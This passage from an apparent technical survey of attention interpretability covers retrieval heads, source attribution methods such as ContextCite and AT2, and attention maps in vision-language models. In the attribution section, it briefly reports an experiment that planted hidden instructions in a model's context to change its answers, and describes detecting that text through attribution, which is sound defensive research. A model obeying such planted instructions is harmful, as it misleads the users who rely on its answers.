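The experiments with S-inhibition heads explained one attention pattern by hand. More recent work, such as *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), tries to explain such patterns more systematically. The paper starts from Anthropic's attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another and the output. A feature is a recurring component of a model's internal vectors that researchers can often describe, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". The earlier graphs treated attention weights as fixed, so they could show that a model output "Sally" because it attended to "Sally", but not why it attended there.

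The new method uses the fact that an attention score is a product of two vectors. If the vector at the reading position is a sum of features a and the vector at the position it reads from is a sum of features b, the score splits into one term for each pair:

score = Σ_a Σ_b aᵀ W b

W combines the head's query and key matrices. The sum also has terms for a bias and for whatever the features miss. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the important heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku were responding partly to names in general and partly to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the aunt-and-uncle features from "Sally" only where these heads compute their attention, the model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic aunts' names instead.

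Another case resembles the name movers and negative heads. When the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend to "banana" if the colour fits and others attend to it if the colour doesn't. A bright cell over "banana" can therefore support "Yes" or "No", depending on the head. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries shifted attention from the first kind of head to the second and changed the answer to "No".

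Self-repair complicates these experiments too. For "Aunt Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to alter roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the other heads. The method also explains attention scores rather than attention weights. The softmax makes each weight depend on the scores at every position, so a complete explanation would have to cover why the head did not attend elsewhere, which still takes manual inspection.

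Other researchers divide the attention score differently. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits it into contributions from pairs of weight components, and *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for a few interpretable directions along which queries and keys match. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) instead calls the attention map "already legible" and focuses on what heads write.

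*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that counts against that view. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied Zambia features to the position of that "a", and the later head tends to link places that don't belong together. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. With the other African countries in its place, the median weight was only 0.27, so the mismatch explains part of the original weight but probably not all of it.

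### Beyond one small model and one template

Wang and colleagues took only a preliminary look at a larger model, GPT-2 medium. They again found a small number of heads with direct effects on the answer, but not all of them attended to the names. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in two of the three most negative heads in GPT-2 medium, and a weaker form of it in Pythia.

Gong and colleagues tested their method on eight models outside the GPT-2 family, using induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed last time. The heads it selected did better than random heads in all eight models, but better than the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five. Ahmad and colleagues studied true-or-false questions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of 81 components, 68 responded roughly linearly to the main signal, and 52 of those opposed it.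 The researchers had chosen components connected with words for truth and falsity, so these proportions don't describe the models as a whole.

Changing the text can matter as much as changing the model. Luger and colleagues examined a head that earlier work had linked to multiple-choice answers, and found that none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It seemed to pick out content more broadly when the model was about to repeat it. Another head, known for measuring line width, also joined the two pieces into which the model splits a year, such as "1" and "776". Its heatmaps and features both suggested that it did this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tested the years one by one, strong attention stopped at 1986.

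## Retrieval heads and source attribution in long contexts

The name mover heads in GPT-2 copy a name from a few words back in a short sentence. People now give language models whole books or case files, and want to know which part of the model retrieved a fact and which passage it came from. Researchers have used attention weights to answer both questions, and checked the answers by removing attention heads or passages.

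### Scoring heads on a hidden sentence

In the needle-in-a-haystack test, researchers hide a short sentence, the needle, in a long, unrelated text, then ask the model a question that only the needle answers. One needle is a sentence about the best thing to do in San Francisco, which is eating a sandwich in Dolores Park when the sun is out. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, used the test to look for retrieval heads, which copy information from the input to the output.

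Each time the model outputs a token, they look up which input token gets a head's strongest attention. The head has copied the token if that input token lies in the needle and is the same as the one the model outputs. If k is the set of tokens in the needle and g_h the set of tokens that head h has copied, then

retrieval score = |g_h ∩ k| / |k|

Suppose the needle is just "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park", each word is one token, and the model repeats it correctly. An invented head might behave like this:

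| Output | Head's strongest attention | Copied? |
|---|---|---|
| eat | "eat" in the needle | yes |
| a | first token of the text | no |
| sandwich | "sandwich" in the needle | yes |
| in | "Dolores" in the needle | no |
| Dolores | "Dolores" in the needle | yes |
| Park | "Park" in the needle | yes |

The head's score is 4/6, or 0.67. It gets no credit for "in", although it was attending to the needle at the time. The size of the weight doesn't affect the score. In a text of 50,000 tokens, a weight of 0.05 may be the head's largest, and it then counts as much as a weight of 0.9.

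Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, varying the position of the needle and the length of the text, from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. They tested 11 models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families, including versions trained further for long texts or chat. Between 45% and 73% of the heads never copied a needle token, and about 3–6% scored above 0.1, the threshold for a retrieval head. In a version of Llama-2-7B trained for long texts, 12 heads copied at least one token in every test, while weaker heads responded only to certain words or contexts.

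Further training hardly changed which heads were retrieval heads. The scores in a base model and its later versions correlated above 0.8. Between model families the correlation was below 0.1, which Wu and colleagues attribute to different pretraining. But we would expect a low correlation anyway, because nothing makes head 5 of layer 10 in one model correspond to head 5 of layer 10 in another.

The retrieval score is based on where a head attends and whether the token there matches the model's output. It doesn't measure how the head affects that output. For example, GPT-2's head 10.7 attends to the correct name but lowers its probability. A head that did the same to words in a needle would get a high retrieval score if the model still answered correctly.

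### Masking chosen heads and random heads

Wu and colleagues tested whether the models depend on these heads by masking them, highest-scoring first, and running the models on new needles. With 50 heads masked, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 out of 100. Masking the same number of random heads lowered scores much less.

Masking only the strongest retrieval heads could make a model mention the sandwich but omit Dolores Park. Masking more heads led it to make up a fluent answer, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. Models sometimes made things up without any masking too, and in those cases the retrieval heads attended mostly to the first token, the usual attention sink. In other failures, the heads were active but copied from the wrong part of the text.

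The masking results are strong evidence that the models depend on the top-scoring heads as a group, but weaker evidence about any single head, since backup heads can compensate for its loss. Random heads are an easy comparison because many of them may be idle on any given text. A harder test would compare against heads that matter just as much for some other task. Even without that test, the fluent wrong answers show that masking did not simply break the model.

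Results on other tasks were similar. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions about recent news articles, so that Mistral-7B-Instruct could not have learned the answers in training. Masking retrieval heads lowered the F1 score of the model's answers by up to 23.1%, while masking random heads had no significant effect.

They also tested the model on general knowledge (MMLU), questions that require combining several facts (MuSiQue) and mathematical word problems (GSM8K). Masking retrieval heads hurt performance considerably when the model wrote out its reasoning, but hardly at all when it gave only an answer. The researchers suggest that in the second case the model answers from knowledge stored in its weights. That explanation fits general knowledge better than word problems, because the model can get a word problem's numbers only from the question. If the model solved few word problems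 without written reasoning, masking could not have lowered its accuracy much.

These results show that written reasoning needs the retrieval heads, presumably to bring facts from the question into each step, but not that the heads do any of the reasoning. The score also can't identify heads that work with meaning instead of exact words. If the model answered "have lunch outdoors", few heads could score at all, even if one of them had supplied the information.

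### Different heads for different tokens

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, applied the same two conditions to one output token at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 of the model's 1,024 heads met them at each step, but 238 met them at least once. The set of qualifying heads changed quickly from one token to the next.

Lin and colleagues argue that a fixed list of retrieval heads misses most of this activity. They compared the active heads at each step with the 20 heads that scored highest overall and found an average Jaccard similarity (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either) of 0.35. But with 13 active heads and 20 on the list, that corresponds to an overlap of eight or nine heads, so around two-thirds of the active heads at a typical step would be on the fixed list.

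They then ran each step twice, first to find the active heads and then with those heads masked. Masking them almost eliminated successful retrieval, and did far more damage than masking the same average number of heads taken from the fixed list or chosen at random. The comparison favours the heads chosen at each step, because the researchers choose them knowing which token the model is about to output. The number of heads masked also varies with each token, while the fixed set may be too small at a step with 25 active heads.

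A further experiment masked more and more of the active heads. Other heads, including some from the fixed list, began to copy in their place, but accuracy still fell from 100% to zero by the time 20 heads were masked. The heads that took over attended to the right token, so an attention plot would have shown retrieval continuing while accuracy fell.

### Heads that connect the question to the evidence

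Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, object that copying from an artificial needle is a poor model of how people use long contexts. They score a head by the attention it pays from the words of the question to the passages labelled as evidence:

score = (1/|q|) Σ_{t in question} Σ_{d in evidence} α_{t→d}

Here |q| is the number of tokens in the question, and α_{t→d} is the head's attention weight from question token t to evidence token d. If a question has four tokens and they give the evidence total weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the head scores 0.25. The model doesn't have to produce an answer, so a head can score well even when the answer would paraphrase the evidence.

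Zhang and colleagues selected query-focused heads in Llama-3.1-8B using 70 questions from LongMemEval, a test of memory for long chat histories. Only eight of the top 32 were also among the top 32 by copying score. Masking the 32 query-focused heads made the model fail almost completely at finding needles. Masking the 32 copying heads did much less harm, even though the researchers had chosen those heads on the needle test itself.

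Definitions based on other behaviour identify different heads. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) describes "contextual heads", which control how a model distributes its attention over the context. It reports that only five of the top 20 contextual heads in a small Llama model were also among its top 20 retrieval heads.

Query-focused heads can also serve as a search engine. Zhang and colleagues rank passages by the attention that these heads pay to them from the question. They first subtract the attention each passage gets when the question is just "N/A", which removes attention that has nothing to do with the question. The table compares rankings from different sets of heads. The BEIR score, from a collection of search tasks, rewards relevant passages near the top of the list, and recall is the share of relevant passages found:

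| Heads used for ranking | Llama-3.1-8B: BEIR | Llama-3.1-8B: LongMemEval recall | Qwen2.5-7B: BEIR | Qwen2.5-7B: LongMemEval recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 random heads | 37.5 | 59.8 | 19.9 | 57.2 |
| All heads | 42.8 | 73.2 | 22.6 | 67.1 |
| 16 copying heads | 43.4 | 81.5 | 27.4 | 70.7 |
| 16 query-focused heads | 47.5 | 85.6 | 31.9 | 83.2 |

Averaging over all heads loses much of the information that a few heads carry. Giving Llama-3.1-8B only the top-ranked passages instead of the full text improved its answers by more than 10% on LongMemEval and on CLIPPER, a test of claims about books. Both tests require combining several pieces of evidence. For the larger Llama-3.1-70B, asking the model to sort the passages itself, over many calls, still gave a better average on BEIR (51.9 against 50.1).

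Zhang and colleagues also criticise copying heads for transferring poorly between domains, citing *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024). That study trained models on artificial long-context tasks and compared the heads' retrieval scores with their scores on the real tasks to see whether the artificial data had trained the same heads.

But the choice of data explains only part of the difference between the two kinds of heads. When Zhang and colleagues used needle tests to choose both kinds, the heads chosen by the question-to-evidence score reached 46.8 on BEIR with Llama, compared with 43.4 for copying heads. Choosing the question-to-evidence heads on real questions instead raised their result only to 47.5. On LongMemEval recall, changing the scoring method accounted for about half of Llama's improvement and nearly three-quarters of Qwen's. Much of the weakness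 of copying heads therefore seems to come from a scoring method that requires exact copies.

A model can find the relevant evidence and still reason poorly from it. On CLIPPER, the top five passages chosen by a 3-billion-parameter Llama model included 94.6% of the relevant ones, close to the 98.2% for the 70-billion-parameter model. But when each model judged the claims from its own five passages, the smaller model scored 24.4% and the larger one 74.1%.

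### Putting retrieval heads to use

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DYSCO*, studied what happens to query-focused heads when a model starts to fail. The model gets a long list of links between nodes and has to follow a path, looking up one link at a time. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B's accuracy at a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, the query-focused heads still ranked the correct link among the top 5%, so the ranking was still useful, but the share of attention they gave that link fell sharply.

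Their method, DySCO, uses the ranking to correct the weights. Before each output token, it runs the lower and middle layers, averages the attention of the query-focused heads and selects the tokens that receive the most. It then adds log β to those tokens' scores in every head, which multiplies their unnormalised weights by β. If the selected tokens have a total weight of 0.1 and β is 3, their total rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9) = 0.25.

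With contexts of 128,000 tokens, DySCO, which boosts attention to tokens that the model's own heads pick out at each step, improved results on two long-context benchmarks by up to 25% in relative terms, with about 4–6% more computation overall. Dangal and Shakya had boosted function words in a similar way and found no general improvement. DySCO's gains are evidence that diluted attention causes some long-context errors, but they don't identify the passage behind any particular answer, because DySCO may boost as many as 8,192 tokens at once.

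Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, used copying heads to create training data. Their method, RetMask, collects answers from a model and from a copy of it with the retrieval heads masked, then trains the model to prefer its normal answers. For comparison, they also took the rejected answers from other sources. The table gives average scores on HELMET, a set of long-context tasks, at 128,000 tokens:

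| Source of the rejected answers | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 46.40 | 44.73 |
| Random heads masked | 47.04 | 45.86 |
| Only non-retrieval heads masked | 47.19 | 45.48 |
| A smaller model | 47.53 | 45.51 |
| Retrieval heads masked | 48.68 | 45.62 |

For Llama, masking retrieval heads worked best, but using a smaller model's answers achieved half the gain. For Qwen, masking random heads did slightly better at this length. Ma and Okazaki attribute the difference to retrieval being spread over more heads in Qwen. Llama's score for writing answers with citations rose 70%, but only from 3.09 to 5.25.

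The training objective allows changes outside the retrieval heads, so the gains may partly come from elsewhere in the model. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) gives some support for this possibility by comparing models that differ only in how they divide their attention layers into heads. Models with fewer, wider heads had about as many retrieval heads and found information in long texts more reliably. The paper links part of the improvement to better adaptation of components that attention plots don't show, including the word vectors and the layers between attention blocks.

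### Removing passages to find the source of an answer

Someone checking a model's answer usually cares less about which head fetched it than about which passage it came from. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, estimate this by removing parts of the context. They call the parts sources, and usually treat each sentence as one. The method works as follows:

1. Save the model's response to the full context.
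2. Remove a random selection of sources, each with a probability of one half, and compute how likely the model now is to give the same response. Repeat this 32 times or more with different selections.
3. Convert each probability p to log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts these values from which sources were present. The coefficient of each source is its score.

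The fitting procedure, LASSO, pushes small coefficients to zero. This makes 32 runs enough, even in one example with a context of 98 sentences, because a response usually depends on only a few of those sentences.

In the story about Mary, the model might answer "office" with a probability of 0.9 when the sentence about the office is present and 0.1 when it is missing. The converted values would be 2.2 and −2.2, so the sentence's score would be about 4.4, ignoring the shrinkage from LASSO.

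Now suppose the context contains the sentence twice. Removing one copy has no effect, so a method that removed one source at a time would give both a score of zero. ContextCite would give each a score of about 2.2, because its random selections sometimes remove both copies. But with m copies, the effect of one copy appears only when all the others are missing, so its score falls to 4.4 / 2^(m−1), which is less than 0.3 for five copies. Cohen-Wang and colleagues likewise expect the linear model to fail when many sources contain the same information.

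Removing a sentence from the context can also change the meaning of what remains. In one example, a context says that John lives in Boston, that Charlie lives in New York and that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John.

Attribution is also difficult when part of an answer depends on an earlier part. If a model writes that someone was born in 1990 and is therefore 34, the age follows from the model's own earlier statement, and ContextCite may find no source for it. *Tokengeist* (2026) addresses such chains in conversations with AI agents by tracing each statement to earlier ones, then tracing those in turn. This helped with both attention-based scores and ContextCite, but each ContextCite calculation took 64 runs of the model, compared with one for attention.

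ContextCite's main practical drawback is the computation it requires, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues put at 32 times that of generating the response. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates the effect of removing one source at a time with less computation, for example by using a smaller model as a stand-in, but smaller stand-ins gave results less faithful to the original model.

### Learning which heads to trust

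Attention weights would be an alternative that needs little computation if they predicted the effects of removing parts of the context. The ContextCite paper tested this by averaging the weights over all heads and layers. The average performed nearly as well as ContextCite with Llama-3-8B but poorly with Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. Someone using averaged attention on a new model would therefore not know in advance how well it would work.

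Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, replaced the average with a weighted sum. Their method, AT2, gives source s the score

score(s) = Σ_h θ_h A_h(s)

A_h(s) is the attention that head h pays to the source, averaged over the tokens of the response, and the coefficient θ_h is the weight given to that head. Training starts with equal coefficients, which is the same as averaging across heads, and adjusts them so that the scores predict the effects of removing random parts of the context. After training, AT2 can score a new response without removing anything.

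The researchers illustrate the difference with a report on an American football game. Asked for Neil Rackers' shortest field goal, Phi-3.5-mini correctly answered 21 yards, then added a second sentence saying that he had made three field goals, of 27, 21 and 25 yards. For the second sentence, one head in layer 19 attended to the three distances, while two other heads attended to apparently unrelated words. Averaged attention gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. AT2 and repeated removal both highlighted words related to the field goals.

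The comparison over whole datasets covered summarisation and question answering:

| Method | Preparation | Cost per response | Accuracy in predicting the effects of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged attention | None | Similar to AT2 | Depends on the model; poor for Phi-3.5-mini |
| AT2 | About 64,000 runs | Less than half of one run | Similar to repeated removal |
| Repeated removal | None | 32 to 256 runs | High, and improves with more runs |

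The 64,000 runs come from 2,000 training examples with 32 removals each. AT2 therefore takes fewer runs in total than a method that needs 32 runs per response once it has been used on more than about 2,000 responses. Its coefficients worked about as well when trained on general instructions as when trained on the task itself, but each language model needs its own.

These results suggest that Jain and Wallace's doubts about attention apply more to the average over heads than to the information in the attention weights. AT2 makes attention a good predictor of influence, but a head with a large coefficient does not necessarily cause the answer. In the bracket models that Li and colleagues studied, some heads' attention predicted which rule a model would follow even though those heads were suppressing that rule.

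A single coefficient per head also can't correct for differences between tokens' value vectors. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also point out that if a model gives "cat" and "dog" almost equal probability, it probably attends to evidence for both, and the attention weights don't show which evidence supports the word it wrote.

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to models that reason about images. The method was trained on cases where the model's final answer was correct, so its estimates may be less reliable when the answer is wrong.

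### Influence and support

A passage can influence an answer without showing that it is true. ContextCite's researchers call attribution contributive if it identifies the sources that caused a statement, and corroborative if it identifies the ones that support it. Suppose a model has read a museum's website and answers that the museum opens at ten on Sundays:

| | The passage supports the answer | The passage doesn't support the answer |
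|---|---|---|
| Removing it changes the answer | The model used the line "Sundays from 10". | The model misread "weekdays from 10", or followed a planted instruction. |
| Removing it changes nothing | The model already knew the hours, or another page repeats them. | The passage is about parking. |

ContextCite and AT2 are methods for finding the passages a model used to produce its answer. Citation checkers test whether a passage supports the answer. A citation that the model writes itself may support the answer even if the model never used the cited passage.

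Users often most need to see which sources influenced an answer without supporting it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted hidden instructions in the context to change the model's answers, and ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. They also took the most influential sources for each answer and asked the same model whether those sources supported it. This distinguished right answers from wrong ones substantially better than asking the model to check each answer against the full context.

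A reader or another model can check whether a passage supports a statement by comparing the two. It is harder to tell from the text alone where the statement came from. *CiteEval* (2025) describes an automatic judge of citations that first decides whether a statement draws on the retrieved documents or on something else, such as the model's own knowledge. The judge was usually right, but confusing these two origins was one of its main types of error.

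### Answers the model already knew

If a model learned a fact in training, removing the passage that states it may not change the answer. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a programming question about an old version of the pandas library. The documentation in the context answers the question correctly, but the model may have learned the same thing in training, so the documentation gets a low attribution score. A user who discarded low-scoring passages would lose the evidence needed to check the answer.

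Trinh and colleagues studied this by controlling what a model had learned. They trained models further on cybersecurity texts and compared how ContextCite and three other methods ranked passages before and after. In Llama-3-8B, agreement between the two rankings was between 0.36 and 0.43 on a scale that gives most weight to the top ranks and where 1 means identical.

They conclude that the methods are unfaithful, because a passage that supports the answer should keep its score whether or not the model already knows its content. That is reasonable for a measure of support, but for a measure of influence a lower score may be correct, since the trained model may no longer depend on the passage. ContextCite describes the same behaviour as unintuitive but consistent with what the method measures. Further training can also change how a model processes text in general, so comparing it with a model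 trained on unrelated texts would show how much of the disagreement comes from the new knowledge.

Trinh and colleagues also tested whether the scores could reveal where an answer came from. They paired each question with three passages from the training texts and three from texts the model had not seen. They adapted the four methods by assuming that a relevant passage with little effect contains something the model already knows. None of the methods could reliably separate the two kinds of passage. The assumption is weak in principle, because a passage also has little effect when another passage repeats it.

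Asking the question without any documents is a more direct check. If the answer stays the same, the model could have produced it from memory, but it may still have used the documents when it had them. Changing the passage to give a different answer tests whether the model follows the text over its memory. If it does, the model can use the passage, but it may not have relied on it when the text and its memory agreed.

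## Vision-language models: attending to the right region and answering wrongly

A vision-language model answers questions about images. Its vision encoder turns each small square of the image, or patch, into a vector, and a language model attends to these vectors as it does to the words of the question. Attention maps over images are persuasive because anyone can check whether the bright area covers the right object, but a model can attend to the right area and still answer wrongly. Similarly, the End-to-End Memory Network answered a task 17 story wrongly even though all its attention weight was on the supporting facts.

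### From one word to a map

Chen, Tan and Shen (2026), in *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs*, set out the usual procedure:

1. Choose a word, a layer and a head, and take the attention weights from that word to every earlier position.
2. Keep only the weights on image patches.
3. Arrange them in the same grid as the patches.
4. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image, filling in the gaps by interpolation.

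LLaVA-1.5, an open model that many of these studies use, divides an image into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches, so the smooth outlines in its heatmaps come from the interpolation. The second step also hides how much attention goes to text. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that individual image patches in LLaVA-1.5-7B get less attention than individual text tokens at every depth, so the brightest patch in a map may have a very small weight.

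Chen and colleagues point out two further distortions. First, the map for a generated word also depends on the words generated before it. In one example, the map for "neck" in "duck neck" highlighted the duck's wing. Second, the special tokens that mark the start and end of the image have their own attention patterns, which also show up in the maps of nearby words. Chen and colleagues therefore take the map from a word in the prompt and subtract the average map of the two neighbouring special tokens.

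With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, this put 9.0% of the map's total inside the region of the object described, compared with 3.3% without the subtraction and 5.8% with a generated word. On a dataset of object parts, though, the generated word did slightly better than the prompt word (8.4% against 7.6%).

### Attention to the evidence when the answer is wrong

Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether models answer wrongly because they miss the relevant part of an image or because they fail to use it. They took questions from VisualCoT, a dataset in which human annotators drew boxes around the evidence for each answer. Most of the questions involve reading text in photographs, scanned documents, receipts or infographics. They counted an image patch as evidence if it overlapped a box.

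They then plotted the average attention on evidence patches and on other patches in each layer, separately for right and wrong answers. In the deeper layers of all six models they plotted, evidence patches got more attention than other patches even when the answer was wrong. In one such case, the model attended to the right region but associated the brand name "Logitech" with a "nano receiver", probably because the two often occur together in training text.

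These averages don't show how often a model attended to the evidence before answering wrongly, because a minority of wrong answers with very strong attention could raise the average. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough count for a different task. It examines 100 wrong answers by LLaVA-1.5 to questions about whether an object was in the picture. In about 15% of them, the attention formed a single tight cluster on the relevant object. For example, the model attended only to a chair and answered "No" to "Is there a chair?"

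Liu and colleagues used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well each layer locates the evidence. AUROC is the probability that a random evidence patch has a higher weight than a random other patch. Suppose two evidence patches have weights of 0.5 and 0.2, and three other patches have weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05. The evidence patch has the higher weight in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random weights would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

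On 100 questions about text in photographs, the best tenth of the layers averaged 0.92 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 0.89 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.80 in the smallest Gemma 3 model. LLaVA's best layers were 14, 15, 17 and 19 of 32, so the best layers were not always the deepest.

### Highlighting what the model attended to

Liu and colleagues then used the attention to help the models. They ran a model just far enough to produce the first word of its answer and averaged the attention maps of its best layers. They replaced isolated bright patches with the average of their neighbours, smoothed the result and used it to darken the rest of the image:

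new pixel = (0.5 + 0.5 e) × old pixel

Here e is the value of the map at that pixel. A pixel with e = 1 keeps its brightness and one with e = 0 loses half of it. The model then answered the question from the altered image. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference, averaged over four datasets:

| Model | Source of the attention map | Original image | Highlighted image |
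|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Its own | 73.4 | 78.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Its own | 69.3 | 75.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Its own | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Its own | 69.3 | 75.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.5 | 49.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.4 | 54.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.3 | 83.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.3 | 82.9 |

The average gain was 5.67 percentage points. The researchers ran out of memory when extracting attention from the last four models, so they gave those models Qwen's maps instead. Those results show that Qwen's attention helps other models, but not that the other models attended to the evidence themselves. The four models that used their own maps gained an average of 5.5 points.

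Darkening an image adds no information about the scene. Apart from the instructions, the second run added only a signal about which regions matter, taken from the model's own attention in the first run. The gain is therefore evidence that the attention carried usable information. It also shows that the model had not fully used this information the first time, because otherwise pointing out the same regions again would not have helped.

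The prompt somewhat weakens this argument. In the second run, Liu and colleagues also told the model to use only words from the picture, especially those in the highlighted region. That instruction alone could increase exact matches when the answer is text in the image. They tested a general instruction to focus on the relevant evidence, which changed the scores by less than one point in either direction, but it didn't include the rule about using words from the picture. They also report no test with randomly chosen highlights. The highlight's location does seem to matter, though, because exact matches fell by 2.4 points when they skipped selecting the best layers.

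The phrase "seeing but not believing" also implies that the model extracted the right information from the evidence patches. But if the vector for a patch doesn't encode the small print on a receipt, a model could attend to the patch and get nothing useful from it. Highlighting changes the input to the vision encoder, so it may improve those vectors instead of helping the model use what they already contained. Researchers could separate the two explanations with activation patching, by copying the vectors of the evidence patches from the highlighted run into the original one and checking whether the answer improves.

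### Focused attention and correct answers

Mann and colleagues tested a common assumption, that an answer is more trustworthy when the attention map is sharply focused. They studied LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, which have 3 to 7 billion parameters, and measured focus in two ways. One is entropy:

H = −Σ_i m_i ln m_i

where m_i is the share of the image attention on patch i. Entropy is 0 if one patch has all the attention and 6.36 if 576 patches share it equally. The other measure is the number of separate bright areas beyond the first.

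Over 3,090 questions, the correlation with correctness was −0.012 for entropy and 0.001 for the number of extra areas. The best attention features for each model, combined, accounted for 8% of the variation in correctness for PaliGemma (an R-squared of 0.08) and less than 1% for the other two models.

Part of the reason is that sharp focus helps with some questions and is unnecessary for others. Attention was scattered in about 22% of LLaVA's correct answers, most of them to questions about the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day. These correct answers, along with the wrong answers that followed perfectly focused attention, pull the correlation towards zero.

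The researchers also trained a probe to predict from the attention maps of all 32 layers whether LLaVA's answer was right. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.725. A probe on a single hidden state, the vector at one position after one layer, had an AUROC of 0.956. So attention contains some information about correctness, but in a form too complicated to read off a heatmap.

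The advantage of hidden states varies a lot. The best probe reached 0.971 for Qwen2-VL but only 0.738 for PaliGemma. Even in LLaVA, a linear probe on the final hidden state reached 0.620, lower than the attention probe. All these results come from yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present. Across four benchmarks, the hidden-state probe beat the model's own confidence in 7 of 12 comparisons.

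It makes sense that a hidden state would be more informative than an attention map, which records only where the model read. The hidden state can reflect what the model read and which answer it is moving towards. For one photograph of three baseball players, LLaVA's attention formed three separate bright areas, yet it answered "Four" with a probability of 0.92. The map looks right, so the error must have come from the content of the patches or from what later layers did with that content.

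### What masking the image tests

Mann and colleagues conclude that attention is causally necessary but does not encode how reliable the answer is. In their account, attention selects the visual features the model needs, and later processing determines whether the model interprets them correctly. To test whether attention is necessary, they masked the 30% of patches with the most attention, and accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma.

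This shows that the models depended on something in those patches. But masking removes the patches from the image, so it doesn't test what would happen if the patches stayed and only the attention changed. Mann and colleagues also report no comparison with masking a random 30% of the patches, which might do considerable harm too.

Two other papers include random controls, with very different results. In *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026), masking the regions with the most attention cut accuracy by 47.3 points, compared with 6.1 for random regions. That model has a separate component for locating visual evidence, so the result may not apply to ordinary attention. *AnswerMap* (2026) reports a test on Qwen3-VL-4B, which has no such component. The researchers blanked an eighth of the image and counted how many correct answers changed:

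| Region blanked | Questions about text in photographs | Questions about objects and their relations |
|---|---|---|
| Most attention, in the best layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Random | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| Highest on AnswerMap | 53.4% | 22.4% |

To make an AnswerMap, the researchers show the model horizontal and vertical strips of the image one at a time and ask whether each contains what the question is about. Each cell's value is the probability of "yes" for its row multiplied by the probability of "yes" for its column. The results show that this model's answers depended heavily on particular regions and its attention was a poor guide to which ones.

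### Errors of perception and errors of use

Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SPD-Faith Bench*, studied how models compare two nearly identical images. They built 3,000 pairs in which one image has up to five edits, such as a changed colour, a missing object or an object in a new position. They describe two kinds of failure:

- **Perceptual blindness:** the model pays almost no attention to the place where the images differ, and guesses. In one example, it failed to notice that two pieces of furniture had changed places.
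- **Perception-reasoning dissociation:** the model attends to the right place but describes it wrongly. In one example, its attention was on food items that differed between the images, yet it called them identical.

The distinction matters when fixing a model, because directing its attention to the difference might correct the blindness but not the dissociation. Lv and colleagues give examples of both but don't count how often each occurs.

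Their benchmark scores can't fill this gap. GLM-4.5V, a Chinese open model, scored 92.5% on sensitivity to differences, but only 58.3% of the differences it described were real. The sensitivity score depends only on how close the model's count is to the true number of differences, so a model that reported three differences when there were three would get full marks even if it had made them all up. Lv and colleagues take the higher sensitivity score as a sign that the model perceives more than it correctly reports, but that score doesn't show that the model perceived the real differences.

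Written reasoning can give better evidence than an attention map that a model extracted the right information. In an example from *Faithful-MR1* (2026), a model correctly wrote that an angle in a geometry diagram was 55°, then used 125° for the same angle in its calculation. An attention map could not have shown that the model had obtained the correct value.

The researchers also measured how much each word of a response depends on the visual evidence. They mask the relevant regions, run the model again on the same response and compare its predictions at each position:

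D_t = KL(p_t ‖ p̃_t)

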